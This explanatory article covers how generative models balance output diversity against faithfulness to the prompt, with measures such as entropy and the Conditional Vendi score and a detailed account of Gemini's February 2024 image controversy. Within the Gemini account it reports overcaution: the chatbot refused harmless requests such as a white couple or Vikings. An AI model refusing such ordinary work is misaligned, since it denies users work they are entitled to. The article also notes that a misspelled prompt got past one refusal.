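# Diversity across outputs versus faithfulness to the prompt in generative models

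## What the two goals are and how they came into conflict

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or other material to match a prompt typed by the user. The prompt may be as short as "a doctor" or "tell me a joke". Developers train language models on very large collections of writing, and image models on very large collections of pictures paired with captions. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can produce both text and pictures from prompts typed into the same text box.

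The same prompt can give different results because the model draws each output at random, which is called sampling. A language model computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Most image models start from random noise and refine it in steps into a picture that fits the prompt, so different noise produces a different picture. The prompt narrows the range of possible outputs, and the training data largely determine how likely each one is.

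Random draws can still look much alike. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured 720,000 pictures from 12 image models and found limited variation in all of them, with less in the stronger models. It also found what it calls default behaviours, where a model gives an object the same attribute nearly every time. For example, 98% of the cookies were round. At that rate, a set of four cookie pictures will show only round ones about 92% of the time. The paper attributes much of the problem to training captions that leave details out. If the caption under a picture of a round cookie reads only "a cookie", the model learns to connect the word with roundness. Language models also repeat themselves. When *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) asked several of them for a metaphor involving time, the answers repeatedly used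 rivers.

A model's defaults draw more objections when they depict people than when they depict objects such as cookies. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E in 2022, requests for a "builder" produced only men and requests for a "flight attendant" only women, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis that described the world in images from Stable Diffusion, another image generator, as "run by White male CEOs", with women rarely shown as doctors, lawyers or judges.

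### Open details and fixed details

When a user asks for a picture of a doctor without saying whether the doctor is a man or a woman, the model has to choose. Gender is then an open detail, meaning a feature that the output must have but the request does not determine. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "an image of an apple", where the open detail is the colour. Most short requests are underspecified, meaning that they leave open at least one detail that matters to somebody.

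Changing the prompt from "a doctor" to "a pope" fixes the person's gender without mentioning it, because only a baptised man can be pope. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for treating "pope" as male in its test set while leaving "CEO" open. A word can also specify gender directly, as "actress" does, and a historical setting can determine it too. Most of the problems in this subject start with historical settings.

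Text requests divide in the same way. Jain and colleagues use two example prompts to separate requests where variety helps from requests where it can only do harm. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, and a model that always replied "Spain" would be correct but of little use to a teacher who wanted twenty different quiz cards. "Name the largest Spanish-speaking country" is meant to be fully specified, so it should get the same answer every time. Even this question is slightly ambiguous, because the largest is Mexico by population and Argentina by area.

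People want two things from a generative model. The first is distributional diversity, which means that when a request leaves details open, the outputs should vary from one request to the next. The second is per-prompt faithfulness, which means that every output should respect the details the request fixes. Diversity is a property of many outputs taken together, so a lack of it is hard to notice. A single picture of a male doctor has nothing wrong with it, and only someone who looks at a few hundred pictures will notice that the women are missing. A failure of faithfulness can be seen in a single output, such as a picture of a female pope given to a user who wanted a real office-holder.

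A model can fail at diversity by not varying a detail that the request leaves open (under-diversification), or at faithfulness by varying a detail that the request fixes (over-diversification). In Jain and colleagues' examples for language models, one model tells the same story however often the user asks for a new one, while another might misstate historical events to make its responses less uniform.

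A set of outputs can be both diverse and faithful to the prompt. A prompt usually fixes some details and leaves others open, so a good set of pope pictures would show men of different ages and builds in different surroundings. The goals conflict when a system varies every detail without distinguishing the fixed ones from the open ones.

### Why developers began to push

By 2023, almost all complaints about how image generators depicted people were that they showed too many white male executives and too few women in white coats. The researchers who built Google's first Imagen model had warned in 2022 of "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and the company withheld a public demonstration partly for that reason, according to AP. In 2015, Google's photo service had labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and the company spent years afterwards trying to prevent offensive outputs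 and to show a wider range of doctors and businesspeople in image search.

Retraining a large model on better-balanced data is slow and expensive, so developers turned to diversity interventions, which are steps added to a system to make its outputs vary more. The simplest is to add a few words to the prompt. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried adding "from diverse gender / racial groups". This phrase is reasonable after "a group of doctors", but it stays the same whatever the prompt. When they applied an intervention of this type to a request for the Founding Fathers of the United States, DALL-E 3 produced a racial mix that the historical group did not have.

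### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure happened in a product that a great many people could use. In February 2024 Google renamed its chatbot, until then called Bard, as Gemini, and in the same month gave it the ability to make pictures, including pictures of people. The feature ran on an image model called Imagen 2, according to Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the company's own account of the affair. (Friedrich and colleagues name Imagen 3, but Google did not bring that model to Gemini until August.)

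The post that set off the dispute showed Gemini's results for fairly ordinary requests for pictures of Australian, American, British and German women. Schoon reports in *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation* that all four prompts produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, pointed out that this was not incorrect. He was right about each picture, since each showed a possible American or German woman, but the objection was to the results as a set. If they were typical, the system had replaced one narrow default with another, which is still under-diversification, only with different people missing. They may not have been typical, because Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that asking for "an American woman" produced at least two who looked white.

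Users then tried historical prompts, where a single picture could show the error. One user asked for a German soldier in 1943, and Gemini refused. When he asked again with "soldier" misspelled, it returned several people of colour in German uniform, according to a New York Times report carried by the Bangkok Post. A colleague of Robertson's tried a version of the same prompt and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man, which Gemini introduced as "diverse" senators. The first woman to serve in the Senate, who was white, took her seat in 1922. Robertson also objected that pictures like these erase a real history of discrimination, because they show people holding offices that the law or custom of the time kept from them.

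The evidence for the most famous pictures is weaker. AP could not determine which prompts produced the images of a Black woman as a Founding Father, and when Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, Gemini produced almost only white men in wigs. Google may already have been patching the system by then, or the results may have varied between requests. The evidence for the soldier and senator images is stronger because journalists generated them themselves.

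Besides producing odd pictures, Gemini refused some specific requests. The New York Times found that it would draw a Chinese couple or a Black couple but not a white one. The reason given was that it could not draw people of a requested ethnicity or skin colour. It also refused one reporter's request for Vikings and another's for an American president of the 1800s.

On Wednesday 21 February, Google said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Krawczyk added that the company would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On Thursday, as Elon Musk and many others accused the company of political bias, Google paused the generation of all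 images of people. On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google's search engine, gave the company's explanation.

Raghavan used example prompts to distinguish the two goals. Somebody who asks for football players or a person walking a dog "may want to receive a range of people", but somebody who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in particular cultural or historical contexts "should absolutely get a response that accurately reflects what you ask for".

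He then named two faults. The tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures took no account of "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and was refusing harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Both faults came to light in the same week, and in some of the same users' screenshots, but they need different repairs. The misspelling in the soldier prompt got it past the refusal but did not remove the unwanted variety, which suggests that separate parts of the system were responsible. Making the model less cautious without correcting the variety would have given more users wrong pictures, and correcting the variety alone would still have left the request for a white couple refused.

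Raghavan mentioned "tuning" but did not explain how it worked. The line about "diverse" senators would fit a system that had added the word to the request before drawing anything, a technique known as prompt rewriting, but a screenshot cannot show whether that happened. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said only that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly". He expected it back within a few weeks, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) reported.

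On 28 August 2024 (9to5Google, 2024), six months after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would resume generating images of people over the following days, using Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, only paying subscribers and business customers would get an early version, starting in English. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clearer product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It did not explain how the new version distinguished requests for a football player from requests for a soldier of 1943. Some free accounts began to get the feature in late February 2025, a year after the pause, according to Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing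 for free Gemini users*.

Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, told AP that accurate or inoffensive results ought to be "a fairly low bar" for a company with Google's data. That seems fair for the 1943 soldier, but it is too hasty as a general verdict. Many requests fall between the soldier and the dog-walker, and a system that takes no risks on any of them returns to the defaults that caused the first complaints. Many systems never moved away from those defaults. Friedrich and colleagues tested nine image models and found that nearly all of them rarely varied details the prompt had fixed, but most varied the open ones far too little. Albuquerque and colleagues were still describing homogeneous outputs in November 2025.

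Raghavan's distinction tells a builder what to aim at and leaves most of the work to do. The questions come in roughly this order:

1. What do diversity and faithfulness mean, exactly enough that somebody could measure them?
2. Which details does a given request fix? "A pope" fixes gender without mentioning it, and people plainly disagree about what "an American woman" fixes.
3. In what proportions should an open detail appear? Half the doctors could be women, or the same share as among working doctors, or some other figure that somebody would have to defend.
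4. How can a system add that variety without overriding what the user asked for?
5. How can a tester catch both errors? A test that only counted the kinds of people on show would have given the 1943 soldiers high marks.
6. What goes wrong when a team turns either goal into a score and pushes it as high as it will go?
7. Who decides where the boundary runs: the company, the user, or somebody with authority over both?

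## Defining diversity and faithfulness precisely

For a given prompt, a model has some probability of producing each possible output. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) writes these probabilities as P(X|T), where T is the prompt, X is the output and the bar means "given". If T is "a doctor", P(X|T) gives the probability of each picture the model could generate.

Faithfulness is a test on one output and its prompt. The test F(x, t) equals 1 if the output x matches every detail that the prompt t specifies, and 0 otherwise. A model's faithfulness on a prompt is the probability that a new output passes. To give partial credit, a tester can instead measure the share of specified details that the output matches, which also takes only one output at a time.

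Diversity depends on the model's whole distribution of outputs for a prompt. To define it, we choose a detail the prompt leaves open, such as the doctor's gender, group all the possible pictures by that detail, and add up the probabilities in each group. The result might be 70% men and 30% women. The model's diversity for that detail and prompt is how widely the probability is spread across the groups.

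This definition names a detail because people cannot judge diversity well without one. Albuquerque and colleagues built pairs of image sets with known answers. In some sets the object stayed the same while a chosen detail varied, and in others the object changed while the detail stayed the same. When asked only which set was more diverse, raters answered correctly 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, no better than chance. When the question named the detail, accuracy rose to 82.5% and 53.3%. Asking raters to count the different values of that detail before comparing the sets raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%. The test used only ten combinations of object and detail, but the differences are large.

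The same paper strictly defines a set as "perfectly diverse" if every value of every relevant feature appears at least once. A perfectly diverse set of bottles would include glass, plastic and metal ones, cylindrical and square ones, and open and closed ones. Since the list of features is open-ended and some features vary continuously, the paper measures only a few chosen ones. For pictures of people, the definition is also too easy to satisfy, because a thousand pictures of doctors cover both genders even if only one shows a woman. A useful measure must account for proportions as well as coverage.

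### Measuring spread with entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about the next output before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Each logarithm measures how surprising a value is, and the formula averages these surprises. If a quarter of a model's pictures show women and the rest show men, the entropy of gender is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.811 bits.

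When a tester pools outputs from many prompts, the entropy mixes two sources of variety. The outputs may differ because the prompts differ, or because the model gives different answers to the same prompt. A standard identity separates them:

H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T)

The conditional entropy, H(X|T), is the average uncertainty about the output X that remains after reading the prompt T. The mutual information, I(X;T), is how much reading the prompt reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model draws one particular cat whenever the prompt is "a cat" and one particular dog whenever it is "a dog". Its pictures vary only because the prompts do, so H(X|T) is 0.

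Pictures do not come sorted into categories, so Jalali and colleagues estimate these terms from similarities. They start from an existing measure, the Vendi score, which a tester computes in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A formula compares the embeddings of every pair of outputs and gives a similarity, which is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for very different ones.
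3. The tester arranges the similarities in a square table, divides it by the number of outputs and computes its eigenvalues, which summarise how the outputs cluster. They add up to 1, so the entropy formula works on them as it does on probabilities.
4. Raising e to the power of that entropy (computed with natural logarithms) gives the effective number of different outputs. Fifty identical pictures score 1, and fifty completely different ones score 50.

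The Conditional Vendi score adds a second table, which holds the similarities between the prompts. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a combined table in which two outputs count as alike only if both the pictures and their prompts are alike. The score is then

Conditional Vendi = exp( H(combined table) − H(prompt table) )

The exponent estimates H(X|T). A companion score, Information Vendi, estimates I(X;T) in the same way, and the ordinary Vendi score is exactly the product of the two scores.

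Jalali and colleagues illustrate the difference with DALL-E 3 pictures of a dog and a bird. In one set, the prompts were similar and the breeds varied from picture to picture. In the other, the same dog and bird appeared in many different scenes because the prompts asked for different scenes. The ordinary Vendi score was higher for the set with different scenes, although that variety came from the prompts. The conditional score was higher for the set with different breeds.

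A second experiment closely matches the distinction between open and fixed details. The researchers generated up to ten kinds of animal with the image model Stable Diffusion XL. Some prompts left the species open ("An animal is rolling in the grass") and others named it ("A fox is rolling in the grass"). As they added more kinds of animal, the ordinary score rose in both cases. The conditional score rose clearly when the prompts left the species open but hardly moved when they named it. The conditional score therefore includes almost none of the variety that the prompts specify.

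The score depends on the embeddings, so if they barely capture a detail, the score will barely reflect variety in it. Even for everyday objects, with the embeddings that worked best, Albuquerque and colleagues found that the ordinary Vendi score matched human judgements of diversity only about 65% of the time, or 80% when the two models being compared differed more. The conditional version also needs many samples. The full score had not settled after 25,000 outputs, while a simplified version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues settled at about 15,000.

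A high or low value is also hard to interpret by itself. For the image model PixArt-α, the conditional score was 82.81 for prompts about dogs and 21.29 for prompts about aeroplanes. Jalali and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that the model treats different subjects unevenly, but dogs may also just look more different from one another than aeroplanes do. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two scores alone.

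### Two systems with the same totals

A small example shows what these measures miss. Half the prompts are "a doctor" and half are "a pope". Users want real popes, so the pope pictures should all show men. System A shows women in half its doctor pictures and none of its pope pictures. System B shows women in a quarter of each.

| | Women among doctors | Women among popes | Women overall | Pooled entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
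|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| System B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |

For system A, gender has an entropy of 1 bit for doctors and 0 for popes, an average of 0.5. For system B, it is 0.811 bits for each prompt. The pooled figures are identical, so counting only women across all outputs would not distinguish the systems, even though one quarter of B's popes are wrong.

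Conditional entropy does distinguish A from B, but it ranks B higher. In an idealised Conditional Vendi score, where two pictures count as alike only if they show the same gender, A gets 1.41 and B gets 1.75. The formula counts both a female pope and a female doctor as variety that the prompt does not explain. The conditional score would also rise in the animal experiment if the model ignored the word "fox" and drew species at random. The score's designers offer it as a measure of diversity alone, so this is a problem only when somebody uses the score as the goal.

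Mutual information is higher for system A, but it measures only how much the outputs depend on the prompt, and they can depend on it in the wrong way. Entropy is calculated from how the percentages are spread, not from which value each percentage belongs to. If system A were reversed, so that all its doctors were men and half its popes were women, all three entropy figures would stay the same. A system that showed only male doctors and only female popes would have the highest possible mutual information, one bit, while getting every pope wrong.

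Each prompt also needs a target distribution, Q(X|T), which gives the proportions in which the outputs should show each value of a detail X when the prompt is T. For "a pope", the target is 100% men. For "a doctor", it is some mixture, which we assume here to be 50% women. System A then hits both targets, and system B misses each by 25 percentage points. If the target for doctors were 25% women instead, B would hit it and A would show too many women, but B would still miss the target for popes.

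A target distribution of this kind defines both faithfulness and diversity. When the prompt fixes a detail, the target gives zero probability to every value the prompt rules out, and any output with such a value counts as over-diversification. The target spreads probability over several values for a detail the prompt leaves open, and a model that concentrates on fewer of them is under-diversified. A model that matched the target on every prompt would satisfy both goals completely.

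Maximising entropy also implies a target, because entropy over k possible values reaches its maximum, log k, only when every value is equally common. A team that maximises entropy on every prompt has therefore chosen equal proportions for every detail, such as the gender of popes.

### A proof that accuracy limits diversity

Some researchers argue that the conflict lies deeper than the choice of target. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, set out to prove an "inherent trade-off" between factual accuracy and diversity, citing Gemini's 1943 soldiers as their motivation. The proof itself is short. Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct, and a model gives the correct one in a share a of its replies. The remaining share, 1 − a, goes to the k − 1 wrong answers. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its errors evenly, so that each wrong answer gets (1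 − a)/(k − 1). Dividing by log k, so that the highest possible entropy equals 1, gives the ceiling:

g(a) = [ −a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) ] / log k

With two options and 80% accuracy, the wrong answer gets 20% of the probability, and the entropy ceiling is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or 0.72. With four options and 70% accuracy, each of the three wrong answers gets 10%. The entropy across all four options is then 1.357 bits, and dividing by the maximum of 2 bits gives 0.68. The ceiling is 0 at perfect accuracy and reaches 1 only when the model's accuracy equals that of random guessing.

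The algebra is correct, and it extends from one question to a set of questions because the curve is concave, so a model's average scores cannot lie above it. But the curve is only an upper bound, and a model can easily score badly on both measures. The two scores also trade off only above chance level. A model that is always wrong on two-option questions has zero entropy, and it could improve both scores by guessing at random.

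Whether the ceiling matters depends on which questions a tester asks the model. Huang and colleagues collected 19 statistics about the United States: six economic (such as unemployment and weekly income), five social (such as voter turnout and crime), and eight on health (such as life expectancy and diabetes). They asked about the highest and lowest group on each, for a total of 38 topics.

Their objective queries ask for a fact. For a language model, the query defines the statistic and asks which group in America has the highest or lowest value, choosing from two genders or four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). Their subjective queries ask for a judgement about individuals that should not depend on the group statistic. For example, a supermarket security guard has to pick which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent theft, and the prompt gives only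 each person's name, age, gender and race. Some versions add material that might encourage a stereotype: the statistic, a news story about a member of one group, or an instruction to answer as a member of a particular group.

The table shows accuracy on the objective queries and normalised entropy on the subjective ones, both as percentages. For the language models, the entropy comes from the scenarios without any added material. The last four rows are image models.

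| Model | Accuracy, gender | Accuracy, race | Entropy, gender | Entropy, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4 | 39.8 | 97.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 44.4 | 97.9 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7 | 47.2 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7 | 44.4 | 97.7 | 94.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.1 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Midjourney | 48.9 | 25.4 | 74.4 | 55.3 |
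| DALL-E 3 | 58.4 | 30.3 | 87.3 | 74.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 52.0 | 22.5 | 82.9 | 39.8 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 49.1 | 23.5 | 67.1 | 57.4 |

GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the factual questions about gender correctly. Its entropy on the subjective questions was 97%, whereas the ceiling would have limited it to 26% if it applied across both kinds of question. This is consistent with the theorem because the two numbers describe answers to different questions. The ceiling applies only when a tester scores one distribution of answers on both goals, and there is little reason to do that. If a question has one right answer, all the variety consists of errors. But the group statistic is not a right answer when the guard has to choose between four strangers, so the model can't be wrong for departing from it.

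Huang and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as confirming the trade-off, because accuracy falls to about chance on the subjective queries while fairness rises. But "accuracy" on those queries measures how often the model picks someone from the group identified by the statistic, so a low figure is desirable and does not mean that the model has lost knowledge. The results for queries that quoted the statistics are more worrying. When the prompt included which racial group had the highest rate, the language models chose a person from that group in 44% to 53% of cases, against 25% by chance.

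The entropy figures for language models also don't measure diversity as defined above. Huang and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, to 0, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time and H(X|T) is close to 0. The variety comes from changing the four people's profiles at random over 100 runs, so it is mutual information. This is a sensible way to check whether a model keeps choosing the same group, but it doesn't measure how much the model would vary its answers to one fixed prompt.

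The image results have a different problem. An objective query asks an image model for a portrait of "a person representing" the highest or lowest value of a statistic, and the picture counts as correct if the person belongs to the right group. No single portrait can show which group has the highest unemployment rate, and an unemployed woman is a perfectly accurate picture of an unemployed person even if the rate is higher among men. Scores near chance are therefore weak evidence that the models lack knowledge. The study also relied on software to judge race from faces, which made errors on about 20% of a hand-labelled sample. (The paper prints this figure as an accuracy, but its reasons for choosing the software only make sense if it is an error rate.)

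The study's main fairness score is even further from a measure of diversity. It combines entropy with the similarity between a model's answers when it is asked about the highest and the lowest group, and a perfect result on either gives a perfect score. A model that always answered "male" would therefore have no diversity but a perfect fairness score. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a model treats every statistic alike. Midjourney's gender entropy on the objective queries was 64%, about what a steady 84 to 16 split would give, but its fairness score was 96%. The fairness score of 30.4 printed for Flux on subjective queries about race appears to be a mistake. Huang and colleagues comment on the sharp drop, but their formula and component figures give 70.3. The printed number is identical to Flux's entry in a different table, which lists distances from the ceiling.

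By November 2025 the paper had a new title, *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, and a new emphasis. Its abstract criticises existing benchmarks for confusing factual correctness with "normative fairness", meaning how a model ought to treat people, and presents the main task as finding the boundary between them. The abstract still mentions trade-offs between the two, but the results fit a boundary much better.

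A cleaner comparison keeps the subject the same and changes only whether the prompt specifies the detail. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts such as "The dog plays in the grass" and "The brown dog plays in the grass". The first tests whether the model varies the colour by default, and the second tests whether it can produce a requested colour. A model could get full marks on both, since no output counts towards both scores. The default score is highest when all the listed colours are equally common, so it assumes a uniform target. That is harmless enough for dogs, but the researchers left people out of the benchmark because they did not want to settle what diversity should mean for people.

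Even on this test, the larger models followed explicit requests better and varied their defaults less. This is a trade-off across the models on sale, but it is unrelated to the ceiling on entropy. In a model whose training data the researchers could inspect, the variety of the defaults had a correlation of 0.85 with the variety of the training pictures. This suggests that the trade-off comes from how developers build the models, including some kinds of training that reduce diversity.

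### Where the goals really conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between diversity and faithfulness comes from badly chosen objectives. A single percentage pooled over all prompts, a demand for high entropy everywhere, and an instruction to diversify every picture of a person all apply one target to prompts that need different ones. Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers fit this pattern. In such cases, a better objective allows more diversity without any loss of accuracy.

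Uncertainty about what the user meant is harder to remove. Suppose that 70% of the people who type "a knight" want an illustration for a history lesson, where nearly every knight should be a man, and 30% want characters for a game, with men and women in equal numbers. The system receives the same prompt from both groups, so it has to use one distribution for both. If it compromises by showing women in 15% of the pictures, it gives some of the history teachers a wrong picture and shows the game designers far too few women. No other percentage satisfies both groups. Only more information about the request would help, either from the rest of the conversation or from asking the user.

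Facts can also fix the proportions in a group without fixing any individual. Suppose nine out of ten members of a profession are men. A picture of a woman at work in it is accurate, and so is a picture of a man, so every output passes the faithfulness test, but the set can still mislead. If half the pictures show women, viewers will overestimate the share of women in the profession. If one in ten shows a woman, the set has demographic factuality, meaning that it matches the recorded make-up of the group, but about 66% of users who ask for four pictures will see only men. People who disagree about which is worse disagree about the target, and measuring the model will not settle that.

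The remaining kind of conflict is technical. A model may be unable to vary an open detail without disturbing a fixed one, even when the target is clear. Most image generators have a setting called classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during generation. Jalali and colleagues note that turning it up makes pictures match the prompt more closely but can reduce variety. A builder who can adjust only this setting must therefore trade one goal against the other. Teotia and colleagues also found features that appeared when the prompt was general but rarely when it asked for them, so users can't always get a feature by asking for it, even if the model is able to draw it.

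Better controls can weaken this link. Jalali and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion XL towards a higher Conditional Vendi score as it generated images, and compared this with steering it towards a higher ordinary Vendi score. The conditional version gave more variety on both measures, and the images matched their prompts about equally well (30.47 against 30.41 on a standard scale). The comparison leaves out an unsteered model, so it does not show how either kind of steering affects that match. Steering towards the conditional score also has the problem of the female pope, because it rewards any variety that the prompt does not explain.

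*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) tests a method for increasing variety in images generated from long prompts, which fix many details at once. Without retraining the model, the method makes small random changes to the numerical form of the prompt, chosen to preserve its meaning. The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing each picture with the key parts of the prompt one at a time, and measured variety separately with the Vendi score. On several recent image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, the method consistently increased variety while keeping the pictures faithful to the prompt.

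## Deciding what a request fixes and what it leaves open

Before setting a target distribution for a detail, one has to decide whether the request fixes that detail. A system has to make this decision separately for each detail. The prompt "a pope eating breakfast" fixes the pope's gender but not the food, so a system that only decided whether to diversify the whole prompt would either vary the gender or fail to vary the food.

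### Why so much goes unstated

Any description of a realistic scene omits most of what a picture of it has to show. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022), written at Google two years before the Gemini affair, explains why. Writers leave out what they take for granted, such as that people in the street wear clothes. They also leave out objects that an action implies: "a monkey cutting a cake" needs something to cut with. And they leave out details that depend on the country. In "a man counting money in a car", local laws determine the look of the banknotes and which side the steering wheel is on.

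The car example also shows that open details can depend on one another. The prompt doesn't fix the country, but once a system has drawn Japanese banknotes, the steering wheel should normally be on the right. Varying each open detail independently would produce many cars whose details don't fit any one country.

A picture often has to show details that a written description can leave out. Hutchinson and colleagues expect that when a model is asked for "a boss addressing workers", correlations in its training data will determine the boss's gender. A developer who adds no diversity intervention therefore still accepts the default those correlations produce.

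They describe two ways to handle the gap. With "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the picture is as vague as the prompt, for example a stick figure or a boss seen from behind. With "ambiguity in, diversity out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings. They consider the second more practical because many ambiguities have no visual equivalent. A "bat" may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and a picture that could be either wouldn't satisfy a user who wanted one of them. Under both approaches, the output must include everything the prompt specifies. If the user asks for eight tall buildings, a viewer should be able to count eight.

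*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) is stricter about defaults. It counts any attribute that the prompt doesn't imply as a hallucination, such as when a wedding cake always comes out tall, tiered and white. That is too strict for a single picture, because every cake has some shape and colour. The objection is valid only when a model repeats the same attributes across its outputs.

### Six sources of constraint

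A person or program reading a prompt needs a list of details to check. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how image models fill gaps, using prompts that deliberately omit details such as gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, the number of people, the background, the viewpoint and the time of day. These details are a reasonable starting list for pictures of people. For each one, the person or program goes down the following table and stops at the first source that settles it.

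| Source of constraint | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit words | "a white veterinarian with a dog" | the vet's race, the presence of a dog | the vet's gender and age, the breed |
| Word meaning | "an actress" | gender | ethnicity, age, the part she plays |
| Institutional rule | "a pope" | gender | nationality, build, surroundings |
| Historical record | "US presidents to date" | which people can appear | pose, setting, style |
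| Plausibility in a setting | "a medieval European farmer" | tools, clothes and crops, and ethnicity to some extent | gender, age, weather |
| None | "a farmer" | that the person farms | nearly everything else |

The order matters when two sources disagree. The stronger one wins, but only for the detail in dispute.

Explicit words are the easiest part of a request to protect. The image model *Lens* (2026) comes with instructions for a prompt rewriter, which may add visual details but must not change any object, attribute, action or setting the user explicitly described. If a user asks for a white veterinarian, the rewriter must keep the veterinarian white. If a user asks for a pope, the pope's gender is less protected because the request doesn't state it. The instructions require additions to be consistent with the description, but the rewriter has to recognize that a woman would be inconsistent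 with "pope".

**Word meaning** comes next because it needs no knowledge beyond the language. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that the image models they tested did better with words like "firewoman", which specify gender, than with "pope", where the model has to infer gender from what it has learned about the office.

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) offers two useful questions for identifying details that a prompt implies but doesn't state, written to check prompts for an image dataset. The first is whether the prompt already names the detail, including by synonym or paraphrase. If it doesn't, the second is whether most adults would confidently infer the detail or, for a named entity or custom, whether anyone who knows it would. For example, "A kettle left on the stove for an hour after it boiled dry" doesn't mention a scorched base, but the picture needs one.

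The second question is riskier when the detail is somebody's identity. Plenty of adults in 1950 would have confidently inferred that a doctor was a man. That was a good guess because male doctors were so common, but nothing about the word or the profession ruled out a woman. For gender, ethnicity and similar details, it is safer to require a rule or a record that somebody could cite.

Institutional rules and the historical record both supply such a citation, but they support different conclusions, because a rule excludes people while a record only lists who has held a position so far. To decide that "King of France" should be male, Friedrich and colleagues queried the public database Wikidata for everyone who had held the title and found only men. French succession law also barred women. The same kind of search finds only men among US presidents, but no law requires this, so the record fixes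 the gender in pictures of past presidents but not of future ones.

**Plausibility in a setting** is the weakest source and the hardest to check. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures from prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", using 100 activities, ten periods and three image models. A language model proposed objects that would be out of place, and a majority vote of three models decided whether each object appeared in the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures flagged. Typical finds, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s, are clear errors, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic verdicts agreed with human majorities 75% of the time.

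Deciding which people belong in a historical image is much harder than ruling out a laptop. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić judged that they could not establish a factual baseline for so many activities, periods and regions, so they used GPT-4o's estimates of the plausible demographic mix. They checked several models' estimates against historical statistics for education, agriculture and work, and GPT-4o had the lowest average error, 4.64. But those statistics gave no figures for race, so the check used continents instead and left the racial estimates untested. The prompts also fix very little about ethnicity because they name a period but no place. "A person listening to music in the 18th century" could be in Beijing, Lagos or Vienna. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić offer the estimates as a reference point, not as the correct way to depict the past.

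A sensible reader would therefore take a prompt's setting to firmly fix the objects and technology, but to fix people's identities only if both the time and the place are clear.

### What a text request fixes

For text, the equivalent of a detail is a part of the answer, such as the conclusion, method, viewpoint or plot. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories according to which of these parts should differ between answers. They have the model classify the request, then instruct it to vary its answer in a way that suits the category. For a maths problem, they tell the model that there is one correct answer and ask for a different way of reaching it. For a riddle or a poem, they ask for changes in features such as tone, genre and point of view.

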